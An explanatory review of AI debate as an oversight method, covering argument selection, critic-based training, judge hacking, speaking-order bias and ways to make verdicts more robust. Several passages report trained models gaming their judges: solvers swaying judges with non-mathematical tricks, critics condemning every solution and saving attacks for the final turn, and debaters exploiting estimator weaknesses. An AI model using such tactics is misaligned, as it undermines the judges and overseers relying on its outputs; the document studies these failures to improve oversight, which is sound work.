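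2. A program checks every quotation against the story and marks it as verified or unverified.
3. A scoring model, which hasn't read the story, reads each version next to a placeholder in which the opponent merely asserts that its own answer is best.
4. The scoring model's probability for the debater's answer becomes that version's score.
5. The version with the highest score goes into the transcript, and the other 15 are thrown away.

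The debaters write 96 arguments in a full debate, and the judge reads six of them. GPT-4 Turbo was both the scoring model and the AI judge, so the arguments were in effect tested on the AI judge beforehand. The human results come from 953 judgments by 21 people on 47 questions.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

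An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time.

These figures show that debate works well with heavily selected arguments, but they don't show that selection is the reason. To study that, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters of varying skill from four models, using different values of $N$ and sometimes letting a critic suggest improvements. They ran a tournament and gave each debater two Elo ratings, as used in chess, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong one. Debaters were stronger when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated models.

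In the Elo system, a player with a 196-point lead is expected to win 76 percent of the time. An accuracy of 76 percent therefore means that a debater is about 196 points stronger when it defends the truth. Adding 100 points to both sides would leave accuracy unchanged, so the rise in accuracy means that skill helped the true side more than the false side.

With consultants, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive, because selection improved the arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers but bad at defending incorrect ones, which left more room for improvement on the wrong side. The same models had the same room for improvement in debates, yet selection helped the correct side more there. The most obvious difference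 is that in a debate an opponent can challenge the arguments.

This result is more surprising because the scoring model's ratings varied more among the false side's 16 candidates than among the true side's, which in the simple model should help the false side. One possible explanation is that the scores were probabilities, and many of the true side's were probably near 100 percent, where large differences in strength look small. In an example from the paper, two candidates scored 99.98 and 95.4 percent, a gap of less than five points, but the corresponding odds are about 6,500 to 1 and 20 to 1. The placeholder may also matter, since a misleading argument can score well against an opponent who says nothing and then lose to one who answers.

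The evidence that selection itself improves human verdicts is weaker. People were less accurate when less capable models debated, but those debates differed in both the models and the methods of choosing arguments. Before the final test, Khan and colleagues ran a series of smaller experiments with GPT-4 models, in which debaters used no selection or at most best-of-4. Only the final test used best-of-16. Human accuracy in debates with fixed transcripts stayed between 86 and 92 percent across all the experiments, including the final test. Each experiment used different questions, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

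### Where the benefit shrinks

When GPT-4 Base, an earlier version without the same training, replaced the original scoring model and GPT-4 Turbo judged the arguments, accuracy was lower and rose less as selection increased. The two models ranked the candidate arguments differently, so an argument picked to convince one was less suited to the other. With human judges, the scorer and the judge are always different. Still, stronger debaters made three different AI judges more accurate even though the same model had done all the scoring, so the mismatch didn't remove the benefit altogether.

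The benefit also depended on the debaters having information the judge lacked, which in the story debates was passages from the text. When the debaters and judge were all GPT-4 and had the same information, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Giving a weaker judge, Claude 2, stronger debaters didn't help either.

Verified quotations seem to have given the true side most of its advantage. Khan and colleagues tested AI judges on transcripts with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The debaters' own words helped the false side, so whether selection favours the truth may depend on whether it picks better evidence or better prose.

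Best-of-16 selection often failed to pick the best evidence, and the honest debater's badly chosen quotations contributed to 67 percent of the wrong verdicts in human-judged debates. The scoring model could compare the 16 versions but didn't have the story, so it couldn't detect that a better quotation existed. Selection also couldn't add the decisive passage if all 16 versions left it out.

Another reason for caution is that the models sometimes conceded instead of lying when they had to defend the wrong answer. A concession makes the judge more accurate regardless of what the honest side argues. Khan and colleagues chose plausible wrong answers to make concessions rarer, and they leave open whether debate would work with models disposed to deceive.

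### Training a solver with and without a critic

Best-of-N chooses among arguments that a model already produces, whereas training can lead the model to find ways to win that it would almost never have tried before. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became somewhat more accurate as debaters trained against each other, but they assigned each debater an answer to defend. Later experiments let the model choose its own answer, which shows whether pressure to persuade leads it to choose the correct one.

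Choosing the most persuasive arguments often doesn't favour the truth when there is no opponent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding solutions that a fixed AI judge accepted as correct. In twelve combinations of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Under one weak judge, the share of solutions accepted rose from 68 to 100 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent. Under a much stronger judge, acceptance rose from 47 to 58 percent and accuracy stayed at 33 percent. Many of the accepted errors were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions, such as one that was correct until its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

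Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic prevents this. In their 2026 experiments, they trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In one version, only the solver addressed the judge. Other versions added a critic, or a critic followed by the solver's rebuttal. The same model played solver and critic, and they used the reference answers only to measure the results. They also repeated the comparison with a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had fewer than 50 words for its response.

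| Who speaks | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Verdicts become steadily less reliable; accuracy peaks at 72.6%, then falls | Verdicts lose reliability fastest |
| Solver and critic | Verdicts stay reliable for much longer; accuracy peaks at 74.7% and holds | Verdicts lose reliability more slowly than with the solver alone |
| Solver, critic and rebuttal | No better than solver and critic in early runs | Most reliable of the three; accuracy nearly matches solver and critic under the standard judge |

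Accuracy peaked at 77.3 percent when training used the reference answers, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the solver alone and that peak. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer who trains on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

Without a critic, the solver learned to influence the judge by methods unrelated to mathematics. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions used one such method. The judge's explanations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts in its reasoning.

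Part of the delay may come from the training setup. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower in the debates, to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. After the same number of steps, the solver in a debate had therefore received less training and had less opportunity to learn how to exploit the judge. This wouldn't explain the higher peak accuracy in debate. It also matters less for the weakened judge, where adding a rebuttal to an existing debate improved results further.

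Competition without criticism wasn't enough to prevent exploitation. Exploitation came faster when the judge chose the better of two rival solutions than when it judged solutions singly. When the solver was told to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win. But under the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors that the judge accepted throughout training.

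They also trained the critic separately, using the reference answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, possibly because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade.

A rebuttal can make up for some of a judge's weakness, but only if the judge can follow it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a minimum level of ability. They also cite a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the system, but oversight succeeded less often in all four as the system grew stronger.

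### Better answers from worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics, and found that accuracy and exploitation of the judge rose together. With a weak judge, the solver's accuracy rose above what it reached without a critic, but stayed below what it reached with the correct answers as its reward. Over the same period, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

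The critic had learned to condemn every solution strongly, whatever its quality. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes saved its attack for the last turn, when the solver could no longer respond. Wells and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which always let the critic speak last and rewarded it only if the judge rejected the solution, so it gained nothing by being honest about good ones. A stronger judge was also swayed, but later and to a lesser extent.

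The solver kept improving while the verdicts got worse because training compares each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 40 percent of incorrect ones. After the critic becomes harsher, the judge accepts 30 percent and 5 percent. Most correct solutions now lose, but they still win six times as often as incorrect ones, so training still favours them. The solver stops learning only when the critic is so effective that the judge accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often.

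Selection can therefore favour true answers while making individual verdicts less trustworthy. This may be acceptable to a developer who discards the debates and keeps the trained solver, but not to someone who wants to rely on one verdict. The result is also preliminary, because the published curves come from a single random seed and the researchers had worked more on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

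*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a clearer failure in models trained on prover-estimator games. In theory, these games reward honest play, but the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Training may therefore not produce honest play even when honesty is provably the best strategy.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* replaces training with best-of-N, which is cheaper and can optimise one player at a time. For each of 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. An AI judge scored the resulting debates.

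Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered their accuracy on the programming problems and proofs but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a critique undid the losses. Adding a rebuttal as well helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on proofs. Choosing the most damaging critique rather than a random one made almost no difference overall. A follow-up comment on the post attributes most of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging over them, and little to picking the harshest.

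This seems to conflict with the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which early runs with an untrained critic went no better than runs without one. The amount of pressure could explain the difference. A solver in training has thousands of attempts to find what a fixed critic misses, while choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions may not be enough to find it. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics might begin to make a difference under more pressure, but warns that its set of questions is too small to settle this.

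One of its examples shows how much the verdict can depend on which critique the judge reads. A program incorrectly calculated the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. The same model wrote two critiques, both testing the program on three points in a row with the walk starting in the middle. In one, the model calculated 6 moves, which agreed with the program, and the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. In the other, it calculated 4 and reported a contradiction, and the judge's estimate was zero.

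The correct number is 5, since the walk takes one move to reach an end and then an average of four to reach the other end. The winning critique was right that the program failed, but its own calculation was wrong. Selecting the more persuasive critique led to the true verdict here. If the program had been correct, the same kind of error could have looked just as decisive.

### The same evidence, presented differently

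All the judges in these training experiments were AI models. The detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues test whether people can be swayed in a similar way, because the alterations did not change the evidence in each story. In each of the 68 debates, one AI argued that the culprit was guilty, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus for naming the culprit.

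The 16 altered versions of each story's debate used four techniques. Eight versions altered the side accusing the culprit, and eight altered the side accusing the innocent suspect. Only the altered side's later turns changed, so a difference in verdicts should reflect the alteration rather than a change of opponent. Separate plans set what a debater argued and how it expressed the argument.

| Technique | Change to content | Shift towards the altered side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
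|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning on early information | Placement of facts already introduced | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Flawed reasoning | None planned | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Technical language | None planned | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Greater length | One added reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined shift is too large to attribute to chance, but no single technique produced a statistically significant effect. Chance could also easily explain the differences between techniques. The interval mainly reflects variation among judges. Because there were only four stories, the effect on new material could differ by more than the interval suggests.

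The way the researchers chose the debates may have made the effect larger. They first tested the altered debates on six AI models and showed people only those that swayed at least one. The 8.6-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of a typical rhetorical change. But a debater could also test its own arguments on AI judges, and best-of-N does much the same thing, so the figure may be a fairer guide to what deliberate selection can achieve.

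Among these mostly stylistic changes, the longer version comes nearest to selecting arguments, because it gave the altered side an extra supporting reason. It also had the largest estimated effect, but the study can't separate the effect of the extra reason from that of the extra words. None of the alterations withheld a decisive fact or replaced weak evidence with strong evidence.

Judges who recognise a technique may be less swayed by it. After giving their verdicts, 30 percent of the judges correctly identified the altered side. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. However, noticing the technique may not have caused the difference, because judges who had already decided against a side may have been readier to call its arguments manipulative. Speaking first also gave a side an advantage.

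### Equal pressure and one-sided advantage

Only one side used the technique in each altered debate, and the main analysis assumed that it worked equally well for the truth and for a lie. The study therefore shows that rhetoric influences people, but it can't show which side would benefit if both debaters learned to use the technique. If the effects were equal, they would cancel out.

Khan and colleagues came closer to that situation by having two copies of a model debate, with arguments selected in the same way for both sides. Selection increased the true side's lead, which suggests that the true side had more to gain from it. With a lone consultant, only one side's arguments were selected, and accuracy fell. Both findings are compatible with the detective stories, because selecting arguments for only one side helps that side whether or not it is right.

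A rough calculation shows when such an advantage would matter. A shift of 8.6 percentage points from even odds is about 0.35 in log-odds. If only the false side had this advantage, and all the questions in an experiment were equally hard, the accuracy of the AI judges in the story debates would fall from 76 percent to about 69 percent. In the experiment on unfamiliar science by Carro and colleagues, judges' accuracy after a debate would fall from 58 percent to about 49 percent. The judges and questions differ too much for these figures to be predictions, but they show that the same technique could reduce accuracy only modestly when judges usually favour the truth, yet remove the truth's whole lead when that lead is small.

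Two copies of the same model can still be unevenly matched, because the debate's rules may favour one role. The critic that always spoke last and the critic with no word limit both had this kind of advantage. An advantage for the critic leads the judge to reject correct solutions, and one for the solver leads the judge to accept incorrect ones. In either case, training will strengthen the advantage, because the model in the favoured role can win without being right.

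The choice of questions can also favour the truth. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that most hurried readers had got wrong. The stories therefore contained enough evidence to convince anyone who looked carefully, and better debaters could find more of it. Mathematics problems similarly have correct solutions that stand up to checking. Kenton and colleagues warn that on more subjective tasks, judges may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. On questions that still divide careful experts, the true side may not have better evidence to select from.

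## Whether the order of arguments changes the verdict

Two debates on the same question may deserve different verdicts if they contain different arguments, so a judge who changes sides between them hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Changing only the order of the arguments is a cleaner test, because a difference in the evidence can't explain a change in the verdict. A judge who simply added up the force of each argument would reach the same verdict in any order.

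Psychologists call the extra influence of what comes first primacy, and of what comes last, recency. Either effect would make a verdict depend partly on the order of the arguments. A judge unaffected by order could still reach a different verdict after reading different arguments, so finding no order effect wouldn't show that selection is harmless.

### Trials, delays and memory

Early research gave no consistent answer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many of the studies that followed Carl Hovland's 1957 book found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither. A hypothesis from 1959 treated persuasion as a form of memory. Under this hypothesis, when one message immediately follows another, the first should interfere with the second and so have more influence.

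Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested the role of timing that year. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes their material as edited transcripts from a court case about a defective vaporizer, with the plaintiff's side gathered into one block. Changing Minds' *recency effect* reports that the first side had the advantage when participants heard both sides together and gave a verdict a week later. The second side had the advantage when a week separated the sides and the verdict followed at once. It also reports that order made little difference when there was no delay at either point, or a week at both.

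Forgetting can explain the recency result. A listener who heard the plaintiff a week ago and the defendant just now remembers the defendant better. The judge of an AI debate has little time to forget, since they usually read everything in one sitting and decide immediately. If order still changes the verdict, the cause is probably something other than forgetting over a week.

Later experiments with mock jurors found order effects over shorter periods. Costabile and Klein (2005), in *Finishing Strong*, reported that jurors remembered incriminating evidence better and convicted more often when it came late in a trial rather than early. Pennington and Hastie (1988), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, varied the order within each side's case in a murder trial, presenting the evidence either in the order the events happened or witness by witness, which scattered the events. Seventy-eight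 percent of participants convicted when only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, compared with 31 percent when only the defence's did.

The conviction rate moved by 47 percentage points even though the evidence itself was the same. Pennington and Hastie explained this by arguing that jurors decide by constructing a story, which is easier when the evidence already follows the story's sequence. This matters for debate because each debater controls the order of its own points, regardless of who speaks first.

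### A model in which the last word wins

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a model that predicts when order should matter. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a belief $B$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Favourable evidence closes a fraction $f$ of the gap between $B$ and 1. Unfavourable evidence removes a fraction $u$ of $B$:

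$$B \rightarrow B + f(1-B) \qquad\text{or}\qquad B \rightarrow B - uB$$

The same piece of evidence therefore changes people's beliefs more when it contradicts what they currently believe. Contrary evidence weakens a strong belief more than a weak one, because a strong belief has more room to decrease.

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and both fractions are 40 percent. If the favourable evidence comes first, it closes 40 percent of the gap to 1 and raises the belief to 0.70. The unfavourable evidence then removes 40 percent of that, leaving 0.42. In the opposite order, the belief first falls to 0.30 and then rises by 40 percent of the 0.70 gap to 1, ending at 0.58. The judge reads the same two items in both orders but picks the side whose evidence came last.

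The two endings differ by 0.16, which is $0.4 \times 0.4$. In general the difference is $f \times u$, whatever the starting belief, so order moves the final belief most when both sides have forceful arguments. But the starting belief does affect whether order changes the verdict. With these numbers, a judge who starts between about 0.28 and 0.72 will side with whoever spoke last, while a judge who starts outside that range will give the same verdict in either order.

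Taking turns doesn't remove the effect. If the two items are the first of three rounds, with every argument equally strong and the same side always going second, the final beliefs are 0.38 and 0.62. Going second in every round increases that side's advantage from 0.16 to 0.24.

The model can also produce primacy if attention fades. If the first item still has a force of 40 percent but the second has only 20 percent, the judge ends at 0.56 when the favourable evidence comes first and at 0.44 when the unfavourable evidence comes first, so the first speaker wins in both cases. The advantage moves to the first speaker once the second item's force drops below about 29 percent, so a judge who reads the second half of a transcript somewhat less carefully could reverse the bias.

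Hogarth and Einhorn used these ideas to predict which effect different tasks would produce when the evidence is mixed.

| Evidence | Belief stated after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long, simple or complex | Tends towards primacy | Tends towards primacy |

With a few simple items, a person who gives a judgment only at the end can start from the first item and adjust once for all the others together, which gives the first item more weight. Complex material is too much to hold in mind, so people update their view after each item even if nobody asks them to, and the last item gets more weight. In a long series, people get tired or settle on a view, and each new item changes their judgment less.

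A six-paragraph debate about an unfamiliar subject looks short and complex, so the model seems to predict that the last speaker has an advantage. But a judge who skims may treat even six paragraphs as a long series. The prediction therefore depends on how the judge reads, which an experimenter can't tell from the transcript.

### Speaking order in the detective stories

The most direct human evidence from AI debates suggests that judges favour the side that speaks first. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, which contained no deliberate rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75 and 32 percent. The gap was smaller in the altered debates, at about 60 and 43 percent, calculated from the published counts.

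Liu and colleagues argue that they could estimate the effect of position without confounding, because the culprit's side spoke first in half of the stories. But there were only four stories, and the order never changed within any of them, so comparing the two orders means comparing one pair of stories with the other.

The table shows why that is a problem. The third column covers the 242 judges who explained their verdicts. The last column comes from a mystery website where people read the complete stories and voted on the suspects. It gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast for either the culprit or the innocent suspect used in the debate.

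| Story | Culprit's side spoke | Judges who were right | Culprit's share of readers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% |

The last two stories had the same speaking order, yet accuracy differed between them by 22 points, as much as the whole difference that Liu and colleagues attribute to order. If order had no effect and the two stories that put the culprit first had been chosen at random, they would still have been the two with the most accurate judges one time in six. The published test gives a probability of less than one in a thousand, but it treats the 369 judges as independent evidence about order even though they judged only four stories.

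The readers' votes somewhat support the opposite conclusion. Judging by those votes, each order had one easy story and one hard one, so difficulty doesn't obviously explain the gap. Judges did better on the stories where the culprit's side spoke first, by 21 points between the two easy stories and 37 points between the two hard ones.

However, the website's readers had the complete stories, while the judges had only the debates, which may have preserved the decisive clues better in some stories than in others. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief wore pointed heels that dented the carpet. Judges who relied on physical evidence such as the dents were right in 29 of 34 cases, while the others were right in 4 of 16. In the two stories where the culprit's side spoke second, judges hardly ever cited physical evidence. The gap could therefore reflect which clues the debates included rather than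 the speaking order.

If the transcripts with the culprit's side first were simply easier to judge, the six AI models that Liu and colleagues used to screen the debates should also have done better on them. On the four unaltered debates, the models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. They chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, whereas human judges chose the first speaker in 71 percent of their verdicts on the same debates. This weakens the idea that the transcripts alone explain the human result, but 24 verdicts on four debates are too few to settle it, and the models may have had a bias of their own.

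Liu and colleagues also report that judges chose the altered side 67 percent of the time when it spoke first and 50 percent when it spoke second. This isn't separate confirmation, because the first speaker in each story always accused the same suspect. A general preference for those four accusations would produce the same pattern.

A first-speaker advantage is still plausible. The first debater introduced the case to a judge who knew nothing about it, so the judge may have interpreted everything that followed in light of that debater's version of events. The last speaker had little to gain from going last, because the closing turns could not add new evidence. But the 22-point difference is between two pairs of stories, and the true effect of order could be much smaller or somewhat larger. Showing some judges the same debates with the speakers reversed would have separated the effect of order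 from the effect of the stories. Most of the text would have made sense in either order, because the debaters wrote their main arguments independently and their rebuttals answered a fixed summary of the other side's case.

### When the second speaker can reply

Experiments with AI judges have found strong order effects, some favoring the first speaker and others the second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage for the second speaker in sequential debates, where the debaters take turns. Four models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions in every pairing, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. An unbiased judge would have given the second speaker about half of the 290 debates in each pairing, but the second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the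 six pairings.

Changing who speaks second also changes what the debaters say, so this isn't a pure order effect. Over three rounds, the second speaker can answer something new from its opponent three times, and the first speaker only twice. The second speaker also has the last word. The researchers couldn't reverse the finished transcripts, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers.

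The way debaters got their sides may also have helped the second speaker. Before each sequential debate, the researchers described to the first speaker a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own beliefs, and asked which side it preferred to defend. Models often switched sides to suit that judge, and the second speaker got the remaining side. But the real judge had no such outlook, because it was instructed to be objective. It also gave the same answer in about 86 percent of the sequential debates on a given question, regardless of who was arguing.

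If the real judge shared the debaters' original beliefs, first speakers would often have chosen the side it was less inclined to accept. The researchers ran each pairing with both models opening, which balanced the debaters' skill but didn't remove this problem, because the opening speaker still chose the side. Their figures therefore combine the benefit of replying, the benefit of the last word and possibly the benefit of having the more acceptable side.

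### The same debate in both orders

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous debates and showed the judge the same arguments in both orders, which isolates the effect of order. Order strongly affected the verdicts of three small open models. The table gives these models' accuracy after the researchers had instructed them to hold a correct general belief about the topic.

| AI judge | Before the debate | True case first | True case second |
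|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |

All three models were more accurate than before when the true case came first and less accurate when it came second. Gemma was right 65 percentage points more often when the true case came first than when it came second, so reversing the order must have changed its verdict in at least 65 percent of the debates. For the other two models, the minimum is just over 30 percent.

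The instruction to hold a belief didn't cause the order effect. Without that instruction, Llama's accuracy was 83 percent when the true case came first and 42 percent when it came second, and Gemma's was 68 and 27 percent. The effect also persisted when the judges were told to hold a false belief. Llama and Gemma gained accuracy only when the true case came first, while Qwen lost accuracy in both orders, but more when the true case came second.

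Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, showed no clear effect of order. With a correct belief, it was right 91 percent of the time when the true case came first and 96 percent when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. So not every AI judge strongly prefers the first argument. But the comparison covers only one capable model, and it is weak evidence about people, who may tire or lose interest as a language model doesn't.

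### Why the direction changes

Part of the disagreement arises because "order" is used for two different changes. Reversing the arguments in a finished simultaneous debate changes only where the judge reads each one. Reversing the speakers in a sequential debate also changes who can respond to whom. The extra reply gives the second speaker an advantage, even if the judge gives every part of the transcript equal weight. That advantage could be legitimate if the reply exposed a real error, but it is a distortion if the first speaker had a good answer and no turn left to give it.

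Speaking first can also be an advantage when there is no separate judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then took a majority vote. They repeated this with ten combinations of models. When the strong model spoke after the weaker ones, it had less influence and the group's answers were less accurate. The first speaker in such a group answers before seeing anyone else's view, and the others read its answer before writing their own. The later speakers both argue and vote, so persuading them early is worth more than speaking last. In an AI debate, the opponent has to disagree, which removes most of this advantage.

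Even when only the position of an argument changes, experiments can differ on whether earlier or later arguments have more influence. Xu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who rearranged viewpoints that several agents had written independently and found that the later ones had more influence. The small judges in Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates favoured earlier arguments. The experiments used different models, questions and ways of asking for an answer, and any of these differences could matter. The belief-adjustment model allows for the same kind of reversal in people, since a modest loss of attention turns an advantage for the last speaker into one for the first.

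The direction of the bias therefore depends on both the judge and the format. A developer can't assume that an advantage measured with one AI judge will hold for other AI judges or for human judges.

### One verdict and the average of many

If each side speaks first in half of the debates, a preference for first speakers helps both sides equally often. Researchers can therefore compare debate with another method by averaging over both orders, without favouring either speaking position. But when Gemma judged with a correct belief, it was right 95 percent of the time in one order and 29 percent in the other. The average, 62 percent, is far from its accuracy in either order.

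Someone who relies on a single verdict sees the result of only one of those orders. Suppose that in 40 of 100 debates the judge always picks the first speaker, and in the other 60 the judge picks the true answer 48 times regardless of order. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, the judge will be right about 68 times in 100. Reversing the order in every debate would change 40 verdicts, but the judge would still be right about 68 times because about as many verdicts would become right as would become wrong.

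Averaging doesn't recover the lost accuracy either. In those 40 debates, the judge is right half the time, no better than guessing. A judge who ignored position and was as accurate in those 40 debates as in the other 60 would be right in 80 of the 100.

In training, choosing the speaking order by coin toss keeps order bias from consistently favoring one side. The reward becomes noisier, but true answers still receive more reward on average if they win more often across both orders. A format that gives each role a fixed place lacks this protection, as with the critic that always spoke last. Even with a coin toss, each debater can still arrange the points within its own turns, as the lawyers in Pennington and Hastie's murder trial could have done.

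The transcript share can measure the size of the effect if the two orders of a debate are treated as two equally common transcripts. If every question followed the averages, order alone would give a share of about 0.46 for Gemma with a correct belief, and about 0.13 for Llama and Qwen. For the human judges in the detective stories, the share would be only about 0.05 even if order caused the entire gap between 63 and 41 percent. Most of the disagreement among those judges would then have come from something else, but a debater could still have raised its chance of winning by 22 percentage points by choosing its place in the order.

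## Ways to make verdicts depend less on selection

Developers can try to remove a selection, average over it, or detect the verdicts it might have changed. Speaking order is the easiest place to start, because there is no reason for it to affect the verdict.

### Equal turns and both orders

If both debaters write each round at the same time, the second speaker no longer gets an extra reply. Carro and colleagues used this format, as did *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The format also helps with a problem that Barnes and Christiano found in debates between people at OpenAI. A dishonest debater who spoke first could approach the question in the wrong way and support that approach with individually true claims, which the honest debater found hard to rebut. When both debaters must write their openings before reading each other's, neither alone decides how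 the debate approaches the question.

The drawback is weaker rebuttal. Every answer comes a round late, and neither side can answer what the other says in the final round. With three turns each, a third of each side's text goes unchallenged, so a debater has a reason to save a misleading point for the end.

Simultaneous turns also let researchers show the same debate in both orders. Averaging the two verdicts treats the sides equally, but comparing them is more useful. In the earlier example of 100 debates, the judge always picked the first speaker in 40 and was right in 48 of the other 60. If the developer keeps only verdicts that stay the same in both orders, those 60 remain, and 80 percent of them are right. This requires two readings per debate and leaves 40 questions without a verdict. With Gemma 3 4B, the AI judge most affected by order, the verdict would change with the order in well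 over half of debates.

An AI judge can read the arguments in the second order with no memory of the first. A person can't, so a different person has to judge the second order, and a difference between their verdicts may come from the judges rather than the order.

### Running the debate again

Repetition addresses the chance selection that happens as a model writes. The developer runs several debates on a question from scratch, gives each to a different judge and takes the majority verdict. If each debate independently gives the right verdict with probability $p$, the majority of nine is right with probability

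$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

| Number of debates | Majority right if each debate is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 9 | 73% | 38% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |

Repeating the debate therefore helps only when errors are due to chance. When they are systematic, because the debaters usually miss the decisive fact or the false side usually has the more persuasive material, more debates make the wrong verdict more certain.

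A developer can't tell from average accuracy which column applies, because $p$ differs between questions. In the detective-story debates, judges were right 72, 66, 51 and 29 percent of the time on the four stories. If those figures held for independent debates, a majority of nine would be right about 92, 84, 52 and 9 percent of the time. The average would rise only from 55 to 60 percent, because majorities would do much worse on the hardest story. The average can even fall. If $p$ is 90 percent for half the questions and 30 percent for the other half, single debates are right 60 percent of the time and majorities of nine only 55 percent.

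This argument for repeating debates is based on arithmetic. Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment repeated debates on the same claims, so it could provide a rough first test.

A variant that uses less compute puts more arguments into a single transcript. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, describe a one-round format that collects several defences in parallel before a judge or an optional jury decides. If one advocate leaves out an important point, another may include it. But the judge has more to read, and advocates built from the same model may all leave out the same point.

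### Nine judges on one debate or on nine

AI debates are cheap to generate, so most of the cost of repeating them is paying human judges. A developer who can afford nine verdicts could have nine people read the same debate or give each of them a different one. The transcript share determines how much this choice matters. The table uses the three cases from the beginning, in which the true side wins 60 percent of verdicts overall.

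| How accuracy varies between transcripts | Transcript share | Nine judges, one debate | Nine judges, nine debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every transcript | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 80% on half, 40% on half | 0.17 | 62% | 73% |
| 100% on six in ten, 0% on the rest | 1 | 60% | 73% |

A share of only 0.17 removes most of the benefit of having a jury read a single debate. If the transcript is one of the worse ones, nine judges are more likely than one to reach the wrong verdict. Spreading the same judges over nine debates takes no more of their time and never does worse in these examples.

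Carro and colleagues formed juries by putting people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three and taking the majority of each group's existing verdicts. The majorities were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each verdict by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent, and 65.3 percent was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

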